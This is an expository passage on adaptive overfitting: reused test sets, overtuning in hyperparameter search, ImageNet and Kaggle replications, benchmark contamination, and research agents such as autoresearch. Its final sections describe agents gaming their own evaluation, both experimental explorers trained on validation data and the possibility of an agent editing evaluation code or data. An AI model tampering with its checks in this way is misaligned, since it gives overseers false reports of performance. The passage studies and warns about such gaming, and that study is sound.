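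With five ranges, each reading can send development in five directions, and ten models give about 12 million possible histories. Hubis and colleagues reduce this with an incremental meter, which shows only the worst reading so far. Because it can never go down, only 3,002 histories remain. For ten models, a tolerance of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.01, the label counts are:

| Method | Labels |
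|---|---|
| A fresh test set for every model | 380,000 |
| Regular meter | 108,000 |
| Incremental meter | 66,000 |
| Models that do not depend on the readings | 38,000 |

The drawback of this saving is that once one model has overfitted badly, the incremental meter stays high, so the developer can no longer tell whether later models are any better.

### Recent uses

The system built by Renggli and colleagues had users at universities and technology companies by 2019, but there is little public evidence that systems of this kind have become routine since. In 2026, researchers used the counting argument again, for AI agents that improve themselves by proposing changes and keeping those that pass a test. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) presents REUSE, which shows the agent only the decision on each change and divides the allowed probability of error among all possible histories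 of decisions. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for coding agents that reuse one validation set, and a formula for the size of that set.

*TAME* (2026) extends the guarantee from one average score to a separate score for each category of task. It also replaces the test set after a fixed number of accepted changes, however many are rejected. With 100 proposals and at most 5 acceptances, the term for possible histories of verdicts in the sample-size formula is 5 · ln 101, or about 23, compared with 100 · ln 2, or about 69, without the limit on acceptances. Dwork and colleagues used the same idea in 2015 in a method that answers many yes-or-no questions about a holdout set, as long as few of the answers signal a problem.

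### Where the guarantees stop

All these guarantees apply only to new data from the same source as the test set. If the image classifier's users switch to cameras that produce darker pictures, the measured accuracy of a network that passed with a 1-point tolerance may be off by far more than 1 point, and the calculation cannot detect this. Renggli and colleagues list this as a limitation of ease.ml/ci. They say detecting such changes would require the reverse of their check, testing one model on many test sets collected over time. Fresh data can also be hard to get. Hubis and colleagues note that developers in medicine often cannot draw new examples whenever an alarm goes off.

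Leakage is harder to control because it depends on people. The count of 2^H histories assumes that developers learn nothing about the test set except the verdicts. Suppose a member of the integration team tells a developer that the network keeps failing on night scenes. If that remark could have been any one of 1,000, it multiplies the number of histories by 1,000, and at a 1-point tolerance the team would need about 34,500 more labels to cover it. Nobody records such remarks, so the team doesn't add the labels. ease.ml/meter uses encryption to keep the test set from developers, but Hubis and colleagues still have to assume that labellers and developers do not exchange information outside the system. That assumption is hard to defend on a small team, where the same people may do both jobs.

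## How often does longer tuning choose a worse model?

An inflated validation score does little harm if the search still ends with the best model it found. The greater risk is that a lucky score makes the search replace a good configuration with a worse one. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) measured how often this happens in published tuning runs. Among runs where tuning could have improved the model, about one in ten ended with a worse model than the one it started with.

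### Overtuning and the gap between scores

At any point in a search, one configuration leads with the lowest validation error so far. The leader's validation error can only fall as the search goes on, but its generalisation error can rise. Schneider and colleagues define overtuning as the current leader's generalisation error minus the lowest generalisation error of any leader up to that point. If E is the generalisation error and c_s is the leader after s trials, then

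overtuning after t trials = E(c_t) − min over s ≤ t of E(c_s).

Researchers estimate E on test data that the search never used.

The gap between a model's validation error and its test error is a different quantity. Suppose a search for the image classifier tries four configurations, each with a lower validation error than the one before, so each becomes the leader. The table shows two possible outcomes on test data.

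| Trial | Validation error | Test error, search A | Test error, search B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 9% | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 6% | 9.5% | 11.5% |

In search A, the gap grows from 1 point to 3.5 points, but the test error falls at every step. The search ends with its best model, so there is no overtuning. In search B, the last leader's test error is 1.5 points higher than the third leader's, so overtuning is 1.5 points. A gap that is the same for every configuration can't cause overtuning, because it doesn't change their order.

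To compare runs on different tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest improvement that any leader made over the first configuration. In search B that improvement was 3 points, so the search lost half of its possible gain. A value above 1 means the final model is worse than the first one, which would have happened in search B if the fourth test error had been 14%.

*When to Call an LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising emotions in conversation, reports a 20-trial search on one data set that raised the validation score 3.4 points above the original model's, but the test score by only 0.35 points. The validation score greatly overstated the improvement, but the tuned model was still slightly better than the original.

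Tuning can be worthwhile even when it results in overtuning. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a search that ends with a 22% error, although a configuration it had earlier ranked best had a 20% error. That result is still much better than a 35% error from another developer who tried only one configuration.

### Early evidence

According to Schneider and colleagues, Andrew Ng warned in 1997 that the model with the lowest validation error may not have the lowest generalisation error, and proposed choosing one from further down the ranking. His method estimates how many candidates a developer can compare before overfitting the validation data, and uses that number to decide how far down to go. It beat choosing the model with the lowest validation error on noisy artificial data, but could be too cautious when there was less noise.

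In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier on each one by gradually lowering its cross-validation error. On average, that error kept falling for all 100 steps, while the true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

They also tuned two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark data sets. Both versions label a new example by its similarity to the training examples. The simple version has one hyper-parameter for how quickly similarity falls with distance, while the flexible version has a separate one for each input variable. Setting these all to the same value gives the simple version, so the flexible version's lowest possible error is never higher than the simple version's.

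After tuning, however, the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the data sets. The flexible version had a significantly lower error on only one, which had 1,300 training examples. On the heart data set, which had 170 training examples and 13 input variables, the flexible version had the better cross-validation score but a test error of 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

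Cawley and Talbot often saw the same pattern when they tuned a related classifier by marginal likelihood, which uses only the training data, so avoiding a validation set doesn't remove the risk. They argue that a score used for tuning needs low variance at least as much as low bias. If the score is too low by the same amount for every configuration, the best one still ranks first, but random errors can put another ahead of it.

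### Seven collections of tuning runs

These experiments showed that overtuning could happen, but not how common it was. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs covering many data sets and kinds of model. The collections record both validation and test results for every configuration, so they could replay each search to see which configuration led at each step. The searches ranged from about 29 to 62,208 configurations.

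About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their possible gain. In about 10%, the final configuration had a worse test result than the first one.

These shares exclude the roughly 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved the test result by at least 0.001 (0.1 percentage points for accuracy). Dividing by such a small gain would make relative overtuning meaninglessly large. With those runs counted, the 10% becomes about 6% of all runs. The share of all runs that ended worse than they began could be higher than 6%, because in some of the excluded runs no later leader beat the first configuration on the test data.

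Test results are noisy too, so some of the measured overtuning is not real. If two successive leaders are equally good, the later one will look worse on a finite test set about half the time.

Overtuning also varied widely between collections. FCNet had the longest searches but showed almost no overtuning. In two others, more than half of the runs showed some overtuning, and more than 15% ended worse than they began. The combined figures depend partly on how many runs each collection contributed, so they don't give the risk for any particular project.

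### Later measurements

*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on 94 biomedical data sets, comparing the configuration that led after 25 attempts with the one that led after 100. In 497 of 1,882 combinations of model and data set, or 26%, the longer search improved the validation score but worsened the test score. With 200 attempts, the share was 29%. Among models with more than 25 configurations to try, the rate after 100 attempts ranged from 13% for support vector machines to 40% for LightGBM, a type of gradient-boosted trees.

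They also compared the tuned models with the same models at their default settings. Tuning gave a better test result in 69% of cases and a worse one in 24%. On tasks with two classes, when tuning made the result worse, the median loss was 1.1 points of ROC AUC and the largest was 24.4. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

The 24% is not directly comparable with the 10% that Schneider and colleagues found. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues started from default settings, which are usually harder to beat than a random first configuration, and they included runs where tuning could gain little. Some models also needed little tuning. TabPFNv2.5, a tabular foundation model, did worse after tuning slightly more often than it did better, whereas tuning improved support vector machines on 94% of data sets.

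*Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) reports milder results. Validation and test results improved together for every search method, with only small gaps later in the search, though the overall curves can hide individual runs that got worse.

The experiments of Fregonara and colleagues give an upper limit on overtuning for images and text. Among 30 random configurations, they compared the highest test accuracy with the test accuracy of the configuration that had the best validation score. Overtuning can't exceed this difference, because every configuration that led on validation score during the search is one of the 30. For eight networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs, the average difference was between 0.08 and 0.18 points. On a language task with 2,767 examples, it was between 1.3 and 2.8 points.

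### What makes overtuning more likely

To find out what affects overtuning, Schneider and colleagues studied 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each. The searches covered every combination of four kinds of model, three metrics, three data sizes and four ways of validating, with ten repetitions on each of ten data sets. They fitted one statistical model to the odds of any overtuning in a search, and another to the share of the possible gain lost when overtuning occurred. The table converts their estimates into multipliers, assuming they used natural logarithms.

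| Change | Odds of overtuning | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five holdout splits instead of one | × 0.77 | × 0.73 |
| 5-fold cross-validation instead of one holdout split | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| 5-fold cross-validation, repeated five times, instead of one holdout split | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
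| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| Neural network instead of Elastic Net | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| XGBoost instead of Elastic Net | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| CatBoost instead of Elastic Net | × 5.0 | × 15 |

Data size has this effect because smaller datasets give noisier validation scores. A holdout split of 500 examples left 100 for validation, so the score of a model with 80% accuracy had a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 5,000 examples, the standard error was about 1.3 points.

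Overtuning was slightly more frequent but much less severe with log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily, than with accuracy. This may be because accuracy on 100 examples can take only 101 values. Many configurations tie, so the top configuration changes less often, but one example classified correctly by chance can decide a change. Log loss also uses the model's confidence on every example.

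The table compares each model with Elastic Net, a linear model with two kinds of penalty. More flexible models were much more prone to overtuning, but the table doesn't rank them reliably. XGBoost and CatBoost are both gradient-boosted trees, and in two of the other collections such models were relatively robust while neural networks overtuned more.

In the model that Schneider and colleagues fitted, the odds of overtuning more than double as a search grows to roughly 380 configurations, then level off. They fall slightly towards the end, but this may only reflect the simple curve used in the model. Schneider and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. It covers only tasks with two classes and doesn't test whether the factors interact, for example whether cross-validation helps more when data are scarce.

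### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation adapts to earlier validation scores, which could make it overtune more than random search. Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two Bayesian optimisers, HEBO and SMAC3, over 250 trials scored by ROC AUC. The odds of overtuning were about 9% higher with HEBO and 21% higher with SMAC3 than with random search. But when overtuning occurred, the share of the gain lost was about a quarter smaller with either optimiser.

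They suggest that Bayesian optimisation is better at finding configurations that do well on both validation and test data. Its surrogate model may also smooth out some of the noise in the scores and steer the search towards regions where configurations consistently do well.

In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn split the validation–test gap into selection bias and the effect of adaptive reuse. According to Schneider and colleagues, Bayesian optimisation produced a larger gap than random search in that paper's experiments on 64 data sets, but slightly better test results. So a developer can reasonably use Bayesian optimisation despite the larger gap.

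### How well the remedies work

A remedy can reduce overtuning without producing a better model. Stopping a search after one trial, for example, prevents overtuning but also prevents any improvement on the first configuration. Schneider and colleagues therefore also measured test regret, the difference in test error between the chosen configuration and the best of all those tried, including those that never had the best validation score during the search. Test regret is a fair way to compare two methods when they choose from the same list of configurations. When the lists differ, the final test results have to be compared directly.

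Cross-validation reduced both overtuning and test regret in the 14,400 searches. Repeating 5-fold cross-validation five times reduced them the most, but it needs 25 training runs per configuration. A single round needs five runs and achieved about four-fifths of the reduction in test regret. Repeating it therefore makes most sense when the data set is small and the model trains quickly.

Early stopping was less successful. The team tested a rule that ends Bayesian optimisation when the largest improvement plausible under the surrogate model is smaller than the uncertainty in the validation score of the best configuration so far. With 5-fold cross-validation, the rule lowered the odds of overtuning by about 42%. But it made the final model worse nearly as often as it made it better, and in most runs the difference was small. Some searches stopped before they reached a truly better configuration.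 The rule also depends on estimating the variance of a cross-validation score, and no unbiased estimator of that variance exists.

Another idea is to set aside extra data just for choosing the final configuration. In a 2018 thesis that Schneider and colleagues describe, Julien-Charles Lévesque tuned support vector machines on 118 data sets and found that setting data aside this way made the final models worse, because it left less data for the search. He got better results by choosing the configuration the surrogate predicted to be best, rather than the one with the best single score.

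Most searches score every configuration on the same data split, whereas reshuffling draws a new random split for each one. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, explain that this can help when an unlucky validation set in a fixed split would make a whole group of similar, good configurations look bad. If each configuration gets a new split, at least one of the group is likely to get a favourable score.

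But reshuffling makes the comparison less fair, because one configuration may get the hard examples and another the easy ones. If a fixed validation set contains many hard examples, it raises every configuration's error by a similar amount and hardly affects their order. In simulations, reshuffling helped when the best configurations were nearly equal and the errors in their scores were only weakly related, but did harm when those errors were strongly related. In theory, it should make almost no difference to k-fold cross-validation, which uses every example for validation exactly once however the developer divides the data.

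The tuning runs are consistent with this account. Across all settings, reshuffling raised the odds of overtuning by about 4% and had no significant effect on test regret. With a single holdout split and ROC AUC, it lowered the odds by about 23% and the share of the gain lost by about 24%, and it also reduced test regret. The gap between validation and test scores still grew by about 5.5 points there, because the winning configuration had often been evaluated on an easy split. Its validation score was therefore more inflated, even though it was a better choice.

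### Tuning that nobody counts

These remedies work only on choices that the search makes. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that data preparation also has hyper-parameters, such as how to fill in missing values or whether to take the logarithm of a variable. People often try several options by hand and keep the one that scores best, without realising that this is tuning.

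Suppose a developer tries two ways of filling in missing values, each with and without logarithms, and searches 25 configurations for each of the four combinations. The developer has compared 100 configurations but may report only the 25 from the last search.

Sauer and colleagues note that automated tuning can handle these options like any other hyper-parameter, although setting this up often takes more programming skill than users in applied fields have. The developer could put all four combinations into one search space. The software would then record all 100 trials, and nested cross-validation could also account for the choice of preparation.

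## Why have heavily reused benchmarks stayed informative?

A whole research field can also tune its models to a benchmark without anyone counting the tests. Thousands of teams test on the same public benchmark, copy the settings of whichever model scored best, and test again. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) notes that tens of thousands of papers have used ImageNet, which has not changed since 2012. Most of these papers developed and tested their models on the same 50,000 validation images. In the worst case, the error in a score grows as √(k/n), so once the number of tests k passes the number of items n, a high score could mean almost nothing. Yet when researchers tested the same models on fresh data, the models that had scored higher on the benchmark nearly always scored higher again.

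### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two benchmarks by repeating the steps that had produced the originals. For CIFAR-10 they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the original images came from. For ImageNet they took 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. No model could have adapted to these images, because nobody had tested on them.

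The change in a model's accuracy then has three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − true accuracy on the old source) + (true accuracy on the old source − true accuracy on the new source) + (true accuracy on the new source − new score)

The first part is due to adaptive reuse and partly chance. The second appears if the new images are harder or easier than the old ones. The third is sampling error, which is at most about 1 percentage point with 10,000 images.

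| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, method from before deep networks | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, method from before deep networks | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

Every model lost accuracy on the new images, but adaptive reuse doesn't explain the pattern. It should have hurt later models most, because they came after more rounds of tuning on the old images. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. The rankings barely changed. On ImageNet, the original leader came third, and the model that had been fourth came first.

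Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They had recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the named object. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set when they used the images that workers chose most often, and 11.8 points lower when they matched the selection frequencies of the original images.

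The matching was biased, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) show in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so luck could affect the result. Suppose eight of ten workers accept a photograph from Flickr and eight of ten accept one from ImageNet. The ImageNet photograph had already passed an earlier selection, while most Flickr candidates were poor, so the Flickr photograph is more likely to owe its eight votes to luck. This is selection bias again, in choosing images instead of models. When 40 new workers judged each image, they accepted the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After the correction for this bias, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

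The experiment cannot rule out that every model lost the same number of points because of adaptive reuse, since an equal loss would not change their order. Such a loss could explain some or all of the remaining 3.6 points, but so could other differences between the two sets of images.

### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's competitions avoid the problem of matching images. The company usually splits each test set at random into a public part, which produces the scores competitors see, and a private part, which it uses once to decide the winner. Both parts come from the same source, so a model that scores much better on the public part has probably overfitted to it.

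In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, focusing on the 34 scored by accuracy. In the four largest of those 34 (about 5,900 to 35,200 submissions each), public and private accuracy rose together. Among the top tenth of submissions, the two differed by at most about 1 percentage point.

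Five of the 34 competitions had clearly higher public scores on average, and all five had unusual test data. One had not split its data at random. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

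They did find signs of mild overfitting. In most of the four largest competitions, public and private scores differed by more than a random split would produce, especially among the top submissions. However, with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a tiny gap can be distinguished from chance.

Reusing a test set can also have a large effect on a single team even when the average effect is small. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on finding signs of the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants. The team at the top of the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions, compares the agents with the private leaderboards because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

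Both replication studies also kept the task the same. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, six different models came first. A ranking can therefore hold on new examples of one task and still change on another.

### Similar models and many classes

One reason heavily reused benchmarks have stayed informative is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would have matched on only 62%.

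The union bound adds up every model's chance of a misleading score, but a model similar to the others adds less than its full chance, so Mania and colleagues could tighten the bound. Suppose a test set of 50,000 images must measure every model's accuracy to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this for about 550 models chosen in advance. A more exact calculation for models with 75.6% accuracy raises the number to 257,397, and accounting for the measured similarity multiplies that by about four.

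The fourfold gain applies to models chosen in advance. For adaptive testing, the argument requires similarity among all the models that researchers might have submitted after any sequence of scores. This similarity cannot be measured fully because some of those models were never built. Mania and colleagues found high similarity among the networks that two large automatic searches produced on CIFAR-10, so the assumption is at least plausible for AutoML.

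The number of classes matters too. Feldman and colleagues proved that biasing a score by a given amount takes more tests when there are more possible labels, which helps protect ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes. But a good model removes much of this protection, so they suggest counting only the images that are hard to classify and, for each, only the labels that are still plausible. If the right label is almost always one of a model's top two guesses, someone trying to inflate the score faces nearly a two-label problem. Roelofs and colleagues also saw much the same pattern in the 40 Kaggle competitions scored by ROC AUC, a measure for two-class tasks, where having many classes can't be the explanation.

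### Short descriptions

A third explanation is that a successful model may depend little on the test results. A researcher may see hundreds of scores but often keeps only a short list of choices, such as a type of network, a learning rate and a penalty.

Arora and Zhang made this precise by imagining an expert who, like Rip van Winkle, fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. The expert knows everything researchers knew then and nothing they have learned since, so the expert's knowledge doesn't depend on test results. If the expert can rebuild a model from a k-bit description, the model is one of roughly 2^k that could be described this way. The union bound then limits the gap between the model's test error and its true error to a small constant times √(k/n), where n is the number of test examples.

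The description can leave out the network's weights, because the expert can train new ones on the training data. Momentum, a long-established training method, takes only a few words to specify, but batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network, needs a full explanation. Researchers invented batch normalisation later and may have adopted it partly because it did well on popular test sets.

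Arora and Zhang wrote descriptions of two well-known networks. ResNet-152 left the right label out of its top five guesses on 4.49% of ImageNet's validation images. Its description took between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they measured English text and whether they assumed the expert already knew AlexNet. With 95% confidence, the true error is then at most 7.4% for the shortest description and 9.5% for the longest. For DenseNet-264, with a measured error of 5.29%, the limits were 8.1% and 10.4%. These limits are loose, but the worst-case formula gives no useful limit after tens of thousands of tests.

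No such expert exists, so the lengths depend on someone's judgement of what the expert would understand. Language models allow a more direct test, because a fresh copy of a model retains nothing from an earlier run.

### Rebuilding models from 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues ran that test with research agents, which are language models that write and run machine-learning experiments and decide what to try next. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus. An explorer agent trained models for up to several hundred rounds and saw a validation score after each round. Whenever it set a new best score, the researchers saved a checkpoint. A second agent summarised the strategy behind that checkpoint in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third, the reproducer, received only the summary, the training data and some starter code. It trained a model without tuning and never saw a validation score.

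One 63-token summary for CIFAR-10 named a common type of image network and gave its layer sizes, learning rate, penalty and batch size. The reproducer had to fill in everything else from general knowledge.

The summary is the only intended route by which the validation data can influence the reproducer's model. If it has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, there are at most V^(B+1) possible summaries. Putting that number into the union bound gives

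ε = √(((B + 1) · ln V + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95% confidence, the margin is 6.2 points with 50,000 validation examples and 19.6 points with 5,000. The formula allows for every string of 32 tokens, including nonsense, so it probably overstates the risk by a lot. The experiment therefore supports the explanation mainly through its results, and only weakly through the guarantee.

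The team used eight data sets. A reproducer matched a checkpoint if its validation result was at most 5% worse, in relative terms, than the explorer's.

| Data set | Task | Validation data | Checkpoints matched with 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Predict income from census answers | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Gene expression (artificial) | Classify from 20,000 measurements | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
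| SST-2 | Judge whether a text is positive or negative | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify small photographs | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| ImageNet | Classify photographs in 1,000 classes | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Remove noise from images, for image generation | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| HH-RLHF | Predict which of two answers people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | Predict text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

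In total, the reproducers matched 38 of 41 checkpoints. Doubling the summaries to 64 tokens gave the same total. In a separate test on WikiText-103, the researchers shortened the summary of a strategy with about 30 non-default choices. Performance stayed the same at 16 tokens and fell sharply at 8, when the summary left out details such as the batch size.

The reproducers might have done well from general knowledge alone, so the team also gave some of them a blank summary on six of the data sets. These models did about as well as the explorer's first checkpoint but worse than its later ones. The 5% tolerance is generous, since the blank-summary models averaged 91.1% accuracy on SST-2, which would count as matching a model with 94%. The gene-expression task is a stronger test, because models with blank summaries reached only 61.8% there, while an explorer in the team's second experiment reached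 about 75%.

### One bit of feedback

In the second experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave the explorer only one bit of feedback after each submission, showing whether the model had beaten the best so far. This was much like the Ladder, but without a score. On all eight data sets, these explorers did as well as those that saw full scores, or slightly better, when tested on further held-out data that no agent could use.

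This suggests that the exact scores added little. Most of the useful changes were large enough to show up as clear improvements, and an explorer that cannot see small differences has fewer chance patterns to follow.

The guarantee is also stronger here, because counting the possible sequences of feedback gives a bound that covers the explorer's own models. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, the 95% margins on the five classification tasks ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual gaps between validation and further held-out data were between 0 and 1.9 points.

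### When the gains come from the validation data

If good strategies are short, a gain that depends on particular validation examples should disappear when another agent works from a short summary. To test this, Bertran and colleagues told explorer agents to maximise validation performance by any means and let them read the validation examples and labels. They also made overfitting easier on several tasks. For CIFAR-10, for instance, they cut the validation set to 200 images, a tenth of them mislabelled.

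At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the result on further held-out data. The researchers then gave reproducers summaries of up to 128 tokens. The reproducers matched none of these 38 checkpoints and failed to match 6 of the other 64. The method therefore detected every case of overfitting and wrongly flagged about 9% of the other checkpoints.

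These cases were easy to catch because the explorers had mostly trained on the validation examples, which the reproducers did not have. A model that gains 2 points in the ordinary way, by repeatedly tuning for a higher score, would fall below both thresholds, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can detect the milder overfitting seen on Kaggle.

In the summary experiment, the bound covers only the reproducer's model. A close match suggests that the explorer's strategy was simple, but it does not guarantee a margin of error for the explorer's own score.

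The other limit is that Claude Opus may have seen the validation data during pretraining. Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that memory explains the results: the explorers improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model, and very short summaries worked badly. They also banned pretrained networks in the ImageNet experiments. Even so, Claude Opus has probably learned from years of papers, unknown to the sleeping expert, whose methods became popular through results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The artificial gene-expression data largely avoid this problem, and the reproducers matched all four checkpoints on those data. Bertran and colleagues recommend repeating the work on data collected after the language model's training ended.

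### Contaminated language-model benchmarks

The ImageNet and Kaggle results come from settings where developers normally train on one set of examples and test on another. Developers of large language models train on vast amounts of internet text, which can include a public benchmark's questions and answers, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model may have no short description, because its weights can store the answers to particular test items, and in that case the third explanation does not apply.

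SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard measure of how well models write software. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Moen (2026), in *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed*, reports OpenAI's evidence that all the leading models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, had been trained on solutions to the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data.

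The benchmark also had faulty tests. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the total. At least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. These tasks are about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%. Near that ceiling, a model can raise its score more by knowing what the faulty tests require than by programming better.

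OpenAI later reported that the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models did become much better at programming in that time, but scores on public tasks can't show how much of the rise came from skill and how much from exposure to the tasks. Testing models on new tasks written after their training ended would separate the two.

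### Choosing which scores to publish

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models, is less exposed to memorised answers because its users keep asking new questions. A user sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

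In a test of how much luck could contribute, two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins and a company tested 27 equally good versions, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

Arena replied that all companies may test several versions and that the bias fades quickly as new votes arrive after release. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. It also said that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected that this doesn't address the problem, because a company can still test dozens of versions, release the highest-scoring one and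 leave the other scores unpublished.

Fresh votes correct for luck, as Kaggle's private scores do, but not for a model built to suit this particular test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the site. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. More votes on Arena would not reveal that the gain is narrow, because they come from the same kind of users asking the same kind of questions.

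## What changes when a language-model agent runs the experiments?

At companies that tested private models on Arena, people still decided what to build and which score to publish. A research agent can make hundreds of those decisions itself in a day or two. It can try changes that no AutoML tool would have proposed, but it may also be able to change the code or data that produce its score.

### What an agent can change

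An AutoML tool picks values from a search space that a person wrote down. If the developer of the image classifier allows 5 to 50 middle units, TPE can't propose 60 units or a new kind of layer. A research agent writes code, so its search space has no fixed boundary. It can add a layer that nobody listed, replace the loss, reorder the training data or delete part of the program. It can also read error messages and draw on what it learned in pretraining about how others have built such models.

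That search space may also include the evaluation. Suppose the developer tells an agent to lower the classifier's validation error and gives it access to all the files. The agent could find a better learning rate, but it could also add the 1,000 validation images to the training set or score the network on easier images. Any of these changes would lower the reported error. TPE can't change the evaluation, because it receives only a number from each trial.

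The statistical guarantees for reused test sets allow for a developer who learns from earlier scores, but they assume that every score is calculated the same way on the same held-out data. They therefore don't cover a score that an agent computes on data it chose itself.

### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a small program called autoresearch in March 2026. It lets an agent improve the training of a small language model. The agent may edit only one file, which contains the model and its training code. A second file prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent must leave it alone. A person writes the agent's instructions in a third. The program then repeats four steps:

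1. The agent reads the current code and earlier results, and edits the training file.
2. The edited code trains the model for five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).
3. The evaluation code measures the model's bits per byte on validation text, which is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte using the model's predictions. Lower is better.
4. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

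The time limit makes the score depend on speed as well as on how much the model learns per step, because faster steps leave time for more of them. The code with the best score is therefore the best for five-minute runs on that GPU, and it may not suit longer runs.

Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Together, these changes cut a larger model's training time by about 11%. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% gain on his company's data after 37 experiments overnight.

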